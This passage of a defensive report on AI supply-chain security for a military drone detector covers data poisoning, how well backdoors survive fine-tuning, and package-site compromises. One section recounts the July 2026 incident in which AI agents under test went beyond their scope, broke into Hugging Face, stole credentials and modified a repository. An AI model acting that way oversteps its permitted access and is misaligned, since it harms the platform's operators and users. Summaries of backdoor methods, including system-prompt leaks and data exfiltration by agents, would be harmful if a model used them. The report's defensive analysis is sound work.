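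A developer therefore cannot rely on clean data to dilute poisoned data, and no single number of poisoned documents is a safe limit for every dataset. For language models trained from scratch, 250 poisoned documents seems to be near the minimum needed to produce even the simplest effects.

It is unclear how far this carries over to image detectors. In Liezenga and colleagues' military-vehicle experiment, the attack success rate never exceeded 10% when 20% of the training images were altered. With 40% altered, it reached at most 52.2%, and a buyer would notice the damage to the detector. Its F1 score on clean images, which reflects both missed and false identifications, fell from 94.2% to 71.5%. But the whole dataset held only 1,456 images, so 40% of it was fewer than 600. If the number of altered images matters more than their share, the same few hundred might work in a much larger dataset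 without damaging performance on clean images.

Other results count against that possibility. Liezenga and colleagues note that the original version of the attack altered 30% of COCO, a far larger collection, and still achieved only 48.5%. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that existing attacks on object detectors still fail in some cases even with a substantially larger poisoned share. Detectors are probably harder to poison through data alone than language models are, although they have been studied much less. A ministry would still be wise to plan as if a few hundred images could be enough.

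### Overhead, infrared and radar images

Researchers have shown that backdoors work on the kinds of imagery that armed forces use, but have established little about how many images an attacker would have to alter in a large dataset. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers added a trigger to satellite images from a public land-use dataset, changed their labels and trained a classifier on the result. It also covers a later method that makes the alteration invisible. Other researchers have planted backdoors in classifiers of radar images, including some trained on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles.

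Thermal images have a single grey channel and little texture, so an attacker has fewer features to use in a trigger. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) describes a trigger that depends on heat. The researchers could switch the backdoor on or off by changing the trigger object's temperature. This change is invisible to the naked eye, so anyone checking infrared training data has to examine the thermal images and cannot rely on ordinary photographs of the same scene.

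### The Pravda network

The closest thing to a known campaign against public training data is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Whether it has poisoned any model is disputed.

Hershkovitz counts the network's seeding of Wikipedia and other open sources as poisoning. Others who share that view note that the network publishes millions of articles a year on sites with few human readers. This makes more sense if the articles are meant for software. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

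Researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* later that year disagreed. In their tests, chatbots repeated such claims in only about one answer in twenty and tended to cite Pravda sites on narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were searching the web and finding little besides those sites.

Neither test settles what happened in training, because a chatbot with web search can cite a page that appeared long after its training ended. Better evidence would come from asking the same questions with search switched off, or from comparing models trained before and after the network's material spread. There is good evidence that the network puts its claims where developers and chatbots may collect them, but much weaker evidence that those claims have changed any model's weights.

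If an analyst's language model finds Pravda pages through search, a ministry can block those sites the same day, but blocking them will not remove claims the model absorbed in training.

### What each check proves

Hashes protect against lapsed domains but not against a dishonest labeller, who changes the data before the keeper computes the hash. They also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, had hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one per dataset verified them. The contractor should also get the hashes and the images from different places, since someone who breaks into a site that hosts both can replace both.

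Strict hash checks discard much harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images, which changes the hash. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches the perceptual hash of the original. For a security-critical system, strict hashing is probably the better choice, provided enough images remain.

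Comparing versions of a dataset can show which files changed and when. Carlini and colleagues used this method to look for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, they found one such domain by comparing how the pictures looked, but its new owner was only serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed by the first of their two later downloads, but they found no sign of an attack. They needed the ownership changes to narrow the search, because far too many pictures had changed. Comparing versions requires a trusted older copy and cannot find poison that was there from the start. The example detector's contractor could ask an ally or a university for a copy of the overhead-image dataset from several years ago.

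The best check for changed labels is to have a second team label the same pictures without seeing the first team's work. The two teams should not share an employer or a label-suggesting tool, or they may make the same mistakes. Agreement is good evidence that a label describes what people see in the picture, but this check would miss the poisoned frogs, because a second labeller would also call them frogs. Honest disagreements can also hide malicious labels. If careful labellers differ on 2% of a million pictures, 250 malicious labels would be mixed in with about 20,000 ordinary disputes. An investigator should look for patterns in the disputes, such as one annotator who repeatedly marks the same kind of tank as a lorry.

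Outlier screening uses software to find pictures that differ from the rest. Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect, a screen that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. The network rebuilds ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar patches badly, so a small area with an unusually large error is suspicious. They trained it on everyday photographs and found that training it on the imagery under test worked no better, which helps a ministry that has little imagery it knows to be clean. Given one patched and one unpatched picture from the military dataset, AutoDetect rated the patched one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. An existing patch detector scored 90%, and a method from factory inspection did little better than chance.

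The test was easier than a real search, because half the pictures had patches and the patches were visible. Suppose a screen catches 95% of altered pictures and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 250 of a million pictures were altered, it would flag about 50,000, and fewer than 240 of those would be altered. People would still have to look through the flagged pictures, though that is far better than looking through all of them.

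A screen may fail completely when the labels are correct and the alteration is subtle. One well-known method, spectral signatures, compares a network's internal responses to pictures with the same label and flags the pictures whose responses deviate most. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that its correctly labelled attack left no outliers to find. A clean result from any screen therefore rules out only the kinds of alteration that the screen can detect.

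### How many pictures to inspect

People will have to look at some of the data whatever software they use. Suppose a dataset has N pictures, of which k are altered, and an inspector examines n chosen at random. Let q be the chance that the inspector recognises an altered picture on seeing it. Each altered picture escapes with probability 1 − qn/N, so the chance of catching at least one is approximately

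P = 1 − (1 − qn/N)ᵏ

The table gives P for 250 altered pictures in 1,000,000.

| Pictures inspected | Inspector recognises every altered picture | Recognises 1 in 10 | Recognises 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 12,000 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 120,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | almost 100% | 92% |

A spot check of 1,000 pictures would probably miss the attack even if every altered picture were obvious. Inspecting 12,000 is practical, since one analyst spending 30 seconds on each would take 100 hours. But that gives a 95% chance of catching the attack only if the analyst never misses an altered picture. For images as subtle as the poisoned frogs, q, the chance that the analyst recognizes an altered picture, may be close to zero, and inspecting more pictures would then help little.

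If the analyst finds no altered pictures in a sample of 12,000, they can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the dataset has fewer than about 250 recognisably altered pictures. Even that few might be enough for an attack. If there are 250, a sample of 12,000 will contain about three of them on average. Deleting those three would barely weaken the attack, so after even one confirmed case the contractor should suspect the whole dataset and trace who supplied that picture and its label.

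Inspectors can improve these odds by choosing where to look. Suppose the ministry mainly fears a backdoor that makes the model label tanks as civilian lorries. In most attacks of this kind, the altered pictures carry the label that the attacker wants the model to give. If 50,000 of the million pictures include a "civilian lorry" label, all 250 altered ones should be among them, and a random sample of about 600 from that group has a 95% chance of including at least one. This would not work for a backdoor that makes the model miss vehicles, because the altered pictures would have a missing box and no false label. Inspectors would have to look for vehicles that have no box.

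The contractor can do all this for the overhead-image dataset because it has a copy. It has no copy of the everyday photographs used to train the public image model, so any evidence that they were poisoned will have to come from the model itself.

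## Checking software libraries and download sites

The contractor for the example detector downloads a framework, several dozen supporting packages and a file of weights. Any of these can carry a malicious program, which is a different threat from a backdoor and needs different checks.

### Programs, weights and the software around them

A malicious program runs when someone installs a package or opens a file. Model files can contain one because developers have traditionally saved them with pickle, Python's standard method, which stores a model as instructions for rebuilding it. A computer that loads the file carries out any instructions in it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) cites 2025 research in which infected model files were still getting past the security checks of popular sharing sites. Such a program could steal passwords,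 or alter training data and weights on the machine where it runs.

A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers. Malware scanners look for harmful code, so they pass a backdoored network as readily as a clean one, and a buyer has to test the model itself. The Directorate does recommend specialised scanners for a related attack that hides pieces of ordinary malware among the weights. Unlike a backdoor, which the right picture is enough to trigger, those pieces are harmless until other code reassembles and runs them.

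Code supplied with a model can also write a behaviour into the weights. Many models come with their own Python files, which the user must run because the standard libraries don't support the model's design. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on one sharing site needed such files. They disguised malicious code as part of a language model's design. When a victim fine-tuned the model on private data, the code made it memorise passwords and similar secrets, and an outsider who later queried the model could recover more than 98% of them exactly. The attack needs no internet connection during training, and the secrets would stay in the weights even if the code were deleted afterwards. Outsiders can't normally query a drone's detector, so the ministry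 should worry less about this particular theft than about supplied code changing what a model learns in fine-tuning.

The software around a model can change its output even when the weights are sound. Most image networks accept pictures of one fixed size, so a library shrinks each picture first. If it shrinks the picture by a factor of r in each direction and keeps only the nearest pixel, it uses 1/r² of the pixels. Reducing a drone frame from 3,840 × 2,160 pixels to 640 × 360, for example, gives r = 6, so the library keeps one pixel in 36. An attacker who knows which pixels the library keeps can change the shrunken picture by altering only those. Lohn shows a photograph of Georgetown University that becomes a picture of a triceratops when shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels, the size one well-known classifier requires.

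This attack exploits an accidental flaw in how some libraries resize pictures, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the library. It also undermines the relabelling check on training data, because a second labeller who looks at the full-size picture will agree with a label that is wrong for the small one. The problem is easy to fix once a developer knows about it. The library should average all the pixels when it shrinks a picture, and inspectors should look at pictures at the size the network receives.

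You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, changed a different part of the surrounding software, the random-number generator. They worked with diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually cleaning up random noise according to a written prompt. At common settings the picture depends only on the noise z, the prompt c and the weights Θ:

picture = f(z, c; Θ)

The researchers replaced the function that supplies the noise, z, with one that returned values they had chosen. When the user typed a prompt the researchers had prepared for, three versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced the attacker's picture exactly. With other prompts, the output resembled that picture much less, scoring 0.22 to 0.28 on a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for random baselines. The weights file never changed, so its hash still matched the official hash.

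You et al. call the attack inherently undetectable, which seems too strong. It requires a malicious package, script or system image on the victim's machine, and comparing everything installed there with a trusted list should reveal it. A vehicle detector normally uses no random numbers once it is running, so this attack would not affect the one on the drone. It could affect any synthetic training pictures the contractor generated.

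### Incidents at package sites

Developers download most Python packages from PyPI, a public site. Lohn counts at least 40 cases of look-alike package names there between 2017 and 2020, and one uploader got more than half a million downloads. More recent incidents have involved the machine-learning tools themselves.

The first concerned PyTorch, one of the two or three most widely used frameworks. Its nightly version, a daily test build, relied on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch's maintainers hosted on their own server. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public Python package index, and the standard installer installed that package instead of the maintainers' version. Anyone who installed the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and 30 may have received the malicious package. It could collect passwords, access keys and other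 files and send them to an outside server. According to press reports, it was downloaded more than 2,300 times before the maintainers responded, about five days after the problem began. The stable version was unaffected.

Ultralytics publishes a package that runs popular versions of the YOLO detector. On December 4, 2024, an attacker made the project's automated build service insert a cryptocurrency miner into a new release, although the public source code stayed clean. The maintainers withdrew the release after about 12 hours, but its replacement came from the same compromised service and also contained the miner. On December 7, the attacker used an old access token to upload two more infected releases. The package had been downloaded tens of millions of times, but only people who installed or updated it in those few days were exposed. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a 2024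 compromise of an unnamed AI library that appears to be this case.

The quick discovery is only mildly reassuring, because a cryptocurrency miner uses so much processing power that its victims soon notice. They would have no such sign if the code had instead altered one class of label in a training set.

In May 2026 a repository on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, impersonated OpenAI. An ordinary hash check does not protect against this.

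### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Two months later, intruders got into Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The site processes uploaded datasets automatically, and the agents got in through a malicious dataset that made a processing machine run the attacker's code. A dataset can therefore be dangerous to the computer that opens it, whatever its pictures and labels contain. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on its models. It had been testing the models' hacking ability, and they were looking for the answers to the test.

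The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to 13. In its August technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran their code on 41 machines, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, according to the account reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

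The agents also obtained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. Many machine-learning projects use libraries that Hugging Face publishes, so a malicious change in a released version would spread to them. OpenAI reports that the agents modified one private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to change the main code. The proposed change never reached a release.

Hugging Face gave its own detailed account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that Hugging Face's review confirmed write access but found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a modified repository. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face meant that no unauthorised changes reached its products, which is how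 Dubach describes the finding in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

OpenAI reports that on July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that their accounts had write access to the platform. Someone with such a credential could presumably replace a model in that user's repository without breaking into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents did add files to some public dataset repositories, but they used these to store stolen data and pass commands. Hugging Face could check its published packages and system images more reliably by comparing their hashes with the expected ones, and they matched. For everything else, the strength of the finding depends on how complete the company's records are. A contractor who recorded the public image model's hash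 before July 11 can download that file again and compare hashes to see whether it has changed.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days before the company cut them off. noze reports that several security tools had produced warnings, but nobody had combined them into one urgent alert. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed its role about ten days after the intrusion. Until then, a ministry that used the site could not have ruled out a hostile state as the attacker.

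### What each defence would have stopped

A team pins its software by fixing the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages require. The installer then rejects anything else until someone changes the list. A contractor who had pinned an earlier Ultralytics release would not have received the cryptocurrency miner. Pinning would not have helped someone who chose the fake OpenAI repository, because the pinned file would have been the malicious one.

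The hash also has to be a modern one. Lohn found in 2021 that many machine-learning libraries did not check their downloads, and that those that did often used MD5, an old method that lets an attacker make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash. Pinned software also goes out of date, so a pinned list needs regular, reviewed updates. TensorFlow's maintainers listed 34 security flaws in 2020, and a serious flaw found in 2019 in NumPy, a mathematics library, affected every framework that used it.

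**Signatures.** A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If OpenAI signs its releases and the user accepts only files with its signature, files from a fake OpenAI repository will fail the check. Signatures did not protect users of the first two infected Ultralytics releases, because the project's real build service produced them and automatically attached genuine signed statements of where they had been built. The two later infected releases had no such statements, so a check that required them would have rejected both releases.

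Publishers can reduce the risk of stolen access tokens by not storing any. Since June 2026, a build service can prove its identity to Hugging Face each time it publishes a model (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). This removes one kind of credential that people leave in public files, but an attacker who controls the build service can still publish through it.

**Safe weight formats.** Some file formats, the best known being safetensors, store only the weights and a description of their layout, so loading the file runs no code. The Australian Signals Directorate judges that these formats rarely have significant drawbacks. They would have stopped the infected model files it describes. Applying the same principle to datasets would probably have blocked the code that gave the agents their foothold at Hugging Face. A safe format would not have stopped the Ultralytics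 miner, which was in the software and not in a weights file. It also does not protect a user who runs Python files supplied with the model, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, and it does not remove a backdoor from the weights themselves.

**Reproducible builds** let anyone rebuild a product from the developer's published source and build instructions and compare hashes. A rebuild of Ultralytics from its clean source would have differed from the infected release. A rebuild of PyTorch would not have revealed the attack, because PyTorch's own package was sound and the false torchtriton was downloaded separately during installation.

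It is much harder to reproduce a trained model. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the rounding differences grow during training, so two runs can produce different weights even without tampering. For the public image model, the contractor also lacks the original photographs. However, the contractor can make the last step reproducible, which is converting the finished detector for the drone's processor. With fixed settings and no new training, two machines with the same software should produce the same file.

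The contractor can keep approved copies of packages on its own server, called an **internal mirror**, and block its other machines from using public sites. If the real torchtriton had been on that server, the installer could not have reached the false one. The contractor can also wait a couple of weeks before adding new releases to the mirror, except for urgent security fixes. That delay alone would have kept out both the false torchtriton and the infected Ultralytics releases.

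But whoever controls the mirror controls what its users install. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 an agent made the company's internal mirror store an attacker's system image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the substitute. A machine that requested the image by hash should have rejected the substitute, which is a good reason to keep checking hashes even on files from inside the network.

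Lohn proposes a similar arrangement on a national scale, a repository of known-good datasets, models and libraries, with NIST setting the standards. This would spare small contractors a lot of checking. The repository would also be a very attractive target, because a bad file in it would carry official approval. Lohn's more modest alternative is a published list of hashes for the most important components. That seems a better starting point, since contractors could use it to check copies they obtain elsewhere.

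### Acceptance checklist for the example detector

Before accepting the detector's software, the ministry should ask the contractor to show that:

- The installation record gives the exact version, source and modern hash of every package, and the ministry can rebuild the system from it on a clean machine with no internet connection.
- No package is a nightly or test build, and none matches a release known to be malicious.
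- The public image model came from an account that its publisher confirms on its own website, with a valid signature if the publisher provides one.
- The weights are in a format that cannot run code. If the model needs its own Python files, a named engineer has read them, and the contractor keeps a fixed copy.
- Two people, working on separate machines, have converted the final detector and obtained the same file as the one on the drone.
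- The drone's software shrinks pictures by averaging pixels, and inspectors have viewed a sample at the size the network receives.
- The same weights give the same detections on the drone's computer and on the ministry's clean machine, apart from small rounding differences.
- The installed software makes no unexplained network connections and changes no unexpected files during a monitored training run and a monitored test flight.

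## Judging whether a base model's backdoor survives adaptation

The contractor for the example detector fine-tunes the public image model twice and then compresses the result for the drone's processor. If the public model contains a backdoor, any of these steps might erase it, weaken it or leave it intact. Researchers have seen all three outcomes, with attack success rates after fine-tuning ranging from zero to 100%. The investigator therefore needs to know both where the model came from and how the contractor adapted it.

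### Why clean data can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the developer's own data, L_clean(Θ). Let a second loss, L_trig(Θ), measure how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants on triggered inputs, so that a low L_trig means a working backdoor. The developer never calculates L_trig. Each training step simply changes the weights to

Θ_new = Θ − η ∇L_clean(Θ)

The gradient ∇L_clean lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked out what one such step does to the backdoor. To a first approximation,

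L_trig(Θ_new) − L_trig(Θ) ≈ −η ∇L_clean(Θ) · ∇L_trig(Θ)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If the sum is negative, L_trig rises and the backdoor gets weaker. If it is positive, training on clean data makes the backdoor stronger. If it is close to zero, the step hardly affects the backdoor.

The sum can be close to zero because clean data rarely contains the trigger. Take a weight w that passes on the signal of a neuron, and let a(x) be the neuron's activity on picture x. The gradient for that weight is

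∂L/∂w = a(x) · δ(x)

where δ(x) is an error signal that training sends back from the later layers. If the neuron is active only when the trigger is present, a(x) is zero on every clean picture. The gradient is then zero too, and a million clean pictures would leave w where it was. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay, but this is slow. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps would shrink an otherwise idle weight by about 1%.

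Real backdoors are seldom this well separated from the rest of the network. The neurons that respond to the trigger take input from neurons that also detect ordinary shapes, and later layers have to turn the trigger neurons' signal into a wrong answer. Fine-tuning changes these shared weights to fit the new task and may break the backdoor by accident. Larger changes make this more likely, so a high learning rate, long training and a very different task all tend to reduce the backdoor's chance of surviving.

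The choice of trigger also affects whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues point out that a common word such as "the" would make a poor trigger, because it would set off the backdoor by accident and fine-tuning would probably overwrite the word's association with the backdoor.

### When the developer freezes most of the network

If a developer freezes the early layers and trains only the last few, every frozen neuron that responded to the trigger still responds to it. But the new last layers were not trained on that signal, and their reaction to it depends partly on chance.

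Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives adaptation in 2017 by adapting a backdoored detector for US street signs to Swedish ones. They kept the convolutional layers, which pick out shapes, and trained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The new detector scored 74.9% on clean signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a comparison detector built the same way from a US model without the backdoor. On signs carrying the trigger, the new detector's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the comparison detector scored 70.2%.

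The backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form. A US detector with a backdoor that caused random misreadings had classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. The neurons that responded to the trigger in the US model still responded to it in the Swedish model, but they no longer reliably caused a wrong answer. The researchers could strengthen the backdoor by amplifying those neurons' signals before handing over the US model. At 100 times the original strength, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 30.8%, but clean accuracy also fell to 59.4%, a drop that a buyer would probably notice.

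In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) found a more dependable way to make a backdoor survive the addition of new layers. They worked with image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features on which a developer trains a small classifier. They altered an encoder so that any picture containing the trigger, a white square in the corner, produced nearly the same features as a reference picture, for example of a lorry. When the developer trains the classifier on clean pictures, it learns that such features mean "lorry", so it also labels pictures with the white square as lorries, even though the developer has never seen the trigger.

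The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on a classifier for traffic signs, 99.1% on one for house numbers and 99.7% on one for everyday objects. All three classifiers were built from an encoder trained on a separate collection of everyday pictures, and their accuracy on clean inputs was generally within a percentage point of normal. The method can target several tasks through one encoder, but each of these figures comes from an encoder altered to target a single task. The method also worked on encoders that Google and OpenAI had released.

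The attack's success depended heavily on the reference picture. Of three lorry pictures, one gave a success rate of 99.7%, but the others gave 11.6% and 0.2%. The backdoor works only if the finished classifier recognises the reference picture as a lorry, and the attacker can't check that in advance. Using all three pictures together raised the rate to 99.2%, so the need for a suitable picture is only a modest obstacle to the attacker.

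### When the developer retrains every layer

Full retraining can change every weight, but the weights behind the backdoor may not change. Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The poisoned BERT was meant to label any review positive if it contained a meaningless string such as "cf". After fine-tuning on clean reviews, it labeled 100% of the negative reviews that contained a trigger as positive. Its accuracy on clean reviews was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. The zero-gradient argument applies particularly well to rare strings, because the weights that represent a string hardly change unless the string appears in the training data.

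The result depended on the training settings. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 reduced the attack's success rate to 65.0%. With smaller batches as well, the most resilient version of the attack still worked 63.1% of the time, or 50% to 56% if the attacker had prepared it on reviews from a different source. Those settings also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by two points. In spam filtering, one version of the attack succeeded only 0.4% of the time, the same rate as for a clean model. Another version succeeded 97.1% of the time but ruined the filter's performance on ordinary email.

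Whether a backdoor survives also depends on where it is in the network. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that fine-tuning removes backdoors in a language model's higher layers, while those in the first layers survive. Fine-tuning usually changes the first layers least, since later tasks can reuse what they compute. Freezing a suspect model's early layers to save time would therefore protect the part where a backdoor is hardest to remove.

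Image models offer clearer cases of backdoors disappearing. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes researchers fine-tuning backdoored models for German street signs on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly. One that the researchers had written into the weights by hand disappeared after one epoch (one pass through the data). A third remained throughout because it was part of the network's design, not its weights. Fine-tuning cannot remove that kind, but an engineer may find it by reading the model's code.

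Fine-tuning on more clean data helps, but a backdoor can still survive it. *Context is the Key* (2024) studied vision transformers, a newer type of image network, that perform several tasks, such as removing rain from a picture. After fine-tuning on the full clean dataset, the trigger still cut the quality of rain removal by 43.5% if the defender did not know which task the attacker had targeted, and by 16.5% if the defender did. The paper recommends fine-tuning any untrusted model on the widest possible combination of datasets.

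### Language models and controllers

The newest experiments mostly use larger models, and they give little support to the idea that ordinary fine-tuning makes a suspect model safe.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) backdoored a language model so that it would reveal its system prompt, the private instructions a company gives a model before users see it, when a request exceeded a set length. They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so accuracy, the developer's usual measure, did not reveal the backdoor.

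Length is an unusual trigger because ordinary text can match it by chance, which may explain part of the fall. In a separate test, the researchers added 100 correctly labeled examples of triggering length to the poisoned training data. The success rate of a backdoor tied to one exact length fell from 97% to 78%, while a backdoor triggered by any text above a minimum length still worked 95% of the time. A few clean examples that happen to contain the trigger may therefore weaken a narrow backdoor but have little effect on a broad one.

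Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that backdoors persisted much more strongly in AI agents, language models that carry out tasks using software tools or websites. Their backdoor made an agent send a user's private data to an outside server. They fine-tuned the compromised tool-using models on clean sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%. They fine-tuned the compromised web-browsing agents on the original training data with every poisoned example removed, and the rate stayed at 100%. In both cases the agents also got better at their legitimate tasks, at least at first.

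Those models began with very strong backdoors, because half of the earlier training examples for the tool-using agents and a quarter of those for the web agents were poisoned. Someone who slips a few files into a public dataset could not poison that large a share, but a malicious publisher of a base model could, because it controls all of the training. Each clean set for the tool-using agents also contained only 70 examples from the airline tasks on which the researchers tested them. The rest were general examples of tool use, which may have disturbed the backdoor less.

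Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for completing tasks instead of showing it examples. They took a model trained on data that was 5% poisoned and gave it three passes over 200 clean tasks. Its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks. Even if it had, the model could have leaked the data, completed the task and still earned the reward.

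A robotics experiment shows that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in world models, which predict how a scene will change after each action and let developers train a robot's controller without moving a real robot. In a simulated walking task, the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned world model on clean data and trained a fresh controller on it. The controller scored 952 on clean inputs and 17 when the trigger was in view. The same procedure with an unpoisoned world model gave 957 and 955, so the trigger alone did not cause the drop.

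Fine-tuning at a learning rate 30 times higher did remove the effect. The controller scored 648 with the trigger and 670 without it, but it had lost almost a third of its normal performance. With less clean data, the same training destroyed nearly all of that performance. A contractor with only a small military dataset could face the same choice between a detector that may still have a backdoor and one that no longer works well.

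A backdoor can also remain harmful after its attack success rate falls. In a simulated robot arm that plans its own movements, clean fine-tuning cut the share of triggered steps on which the arm closely followed the attacker's chosen direction from 95% to 39%. The attacker had lost precise control but could still make the arm fail, as it completed only 8% of its tasks with the trigger in view, compared with 81% without it.

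Riaño and colleagues also describe INFUSE, an attack on robot base models that combine vision, language and action. It puts the backdoor in the parts of the network that fine-tuning changes least, where it survived extensive further training. A developer who follows a common fine-tuning recipe makes it easier for such an attacker to predict which weights those will be.

### Overhead images and object detectors

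In the example detector, the contractor makes an attacker's task harder in two ways, by moving from everyday photographs to overhead images and by turning an image classifier into a detector. Recent research on the first change is less reassuring than earlier work.

Older image backdoors often relied on frozen layers. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) cite one whose success rate dropped from 99% to 0% when the victim trained all the layers. They then built an attack meant to survive retraining of all the layers on a new kind of image. The attacker uses their own small dataset to train the base model on the backdoor and on a task like the victim's at the same time. Before release, the attacker suppresses the backdoor so that the base model behaves normally even when the trigger is present. The victim's fine-tuning on clean data then restores the backdoor, presumably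 because it changes the suppression more than the underlying behaviour.

One of their tests used overhead scenes. The base models had learned from ImageNet's everyday photographs, the attacker had one collection of overhead pictures, and the victim fine-tuned every layer on a different collection. The attacker wanted any triggered scene to come out as "parking lot". These are the results for ResNet50, a widely used image network:

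| Attack | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning | Scenes that the trigger changed to "parking lot" |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| FAB | 86.9% | 17.9% |
| Hibernated | 89.5% | 12.3% |
| Latent | 87.8% | 0.1% |

The last column leaves out scenes that really were parking lots and scenes that the model already mistook for parking lots without the trigger. In the same researchers' test on tissue slides, the Latent attack had an apparent success rate of 57.0%, but the trigger changed the answer on only 1.9% of the slides left after the same exclusions. The rest of the apparent success came from slides that the model would have put in the attacker's class anyway. To find out whether a backdoor has survived, an investigator should compare the model's answers on each picture with and without the trigger, and run the same pictures through a detector built from a clean base model.

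This experiment weakens the argument that a large change of task will protect the ministry. It also shows that a test of the public image model before fine-tuning could miss a backdoor that appears only afterwards. But the attacker had to guess the kind of task and choose a class that meant the same thing in both collections, and the method is not supposed to transfer to unrelated tasks. CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, was also harder to compromise than ResNet50, probably because fine-tuning changed its features more. The trigger was a faint digital pattern across the whole picture, which an enemy would find hard to reproduce with a patch on a tank.

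In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) planted backdoors in scene classifiers and in models that label each part of an overhead image. An investigator can't use their results to judge whether a backdoor in a public base model would survive adaptation.

There is even less evidence on detectors. The Swedish sign test used one and found that the backdoor partly survived fine-tuning with frozen layers. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a reason to expect backdoors to persist when developers retrain more of the network. A detector makes many predictions for each picture, and the standard loss spreads any correction across all of them, so the few predictions involved in the backdoor may receive little of it. That argument concerns deliberate repair, but ordinary fine-tuning uses the same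 kind of loss and doesn't target the backdoor.

The type of model the contractor starts from also matters. *DETOUR* (2026) notes that developers commonly reuse whole pretrained detectors. A contractor who did so would inherit the layers that propose and place boxes as well as those that recognise shapes. More of the computation linking a backdoor's trigger to the wrong answer could then survive unchanged than if the contractor had added new detection layers to an image classifier.

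The investigator should look for more than one kind of failure afterwards. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes attacks in which a single trigger causes a detector to misclassify, miss and invent objects across an entire scene. If the contractor checks only whether tanks are misclassified as lorries, it could record a success rate of zero for a detector that now misses the tanks entirely.

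### Merging and compression

Developers sometimes combine several fine-tuned models by adding up their changes to a common base model. If Θ₀ is the base and Θ₁ and Θ₂ are two models fine-tuned from it, the merged weights are

Θ_merged = Θ₀ + α₁(Θ₁ − Θ₀) + α₂(Θ₂ − Θ₀)

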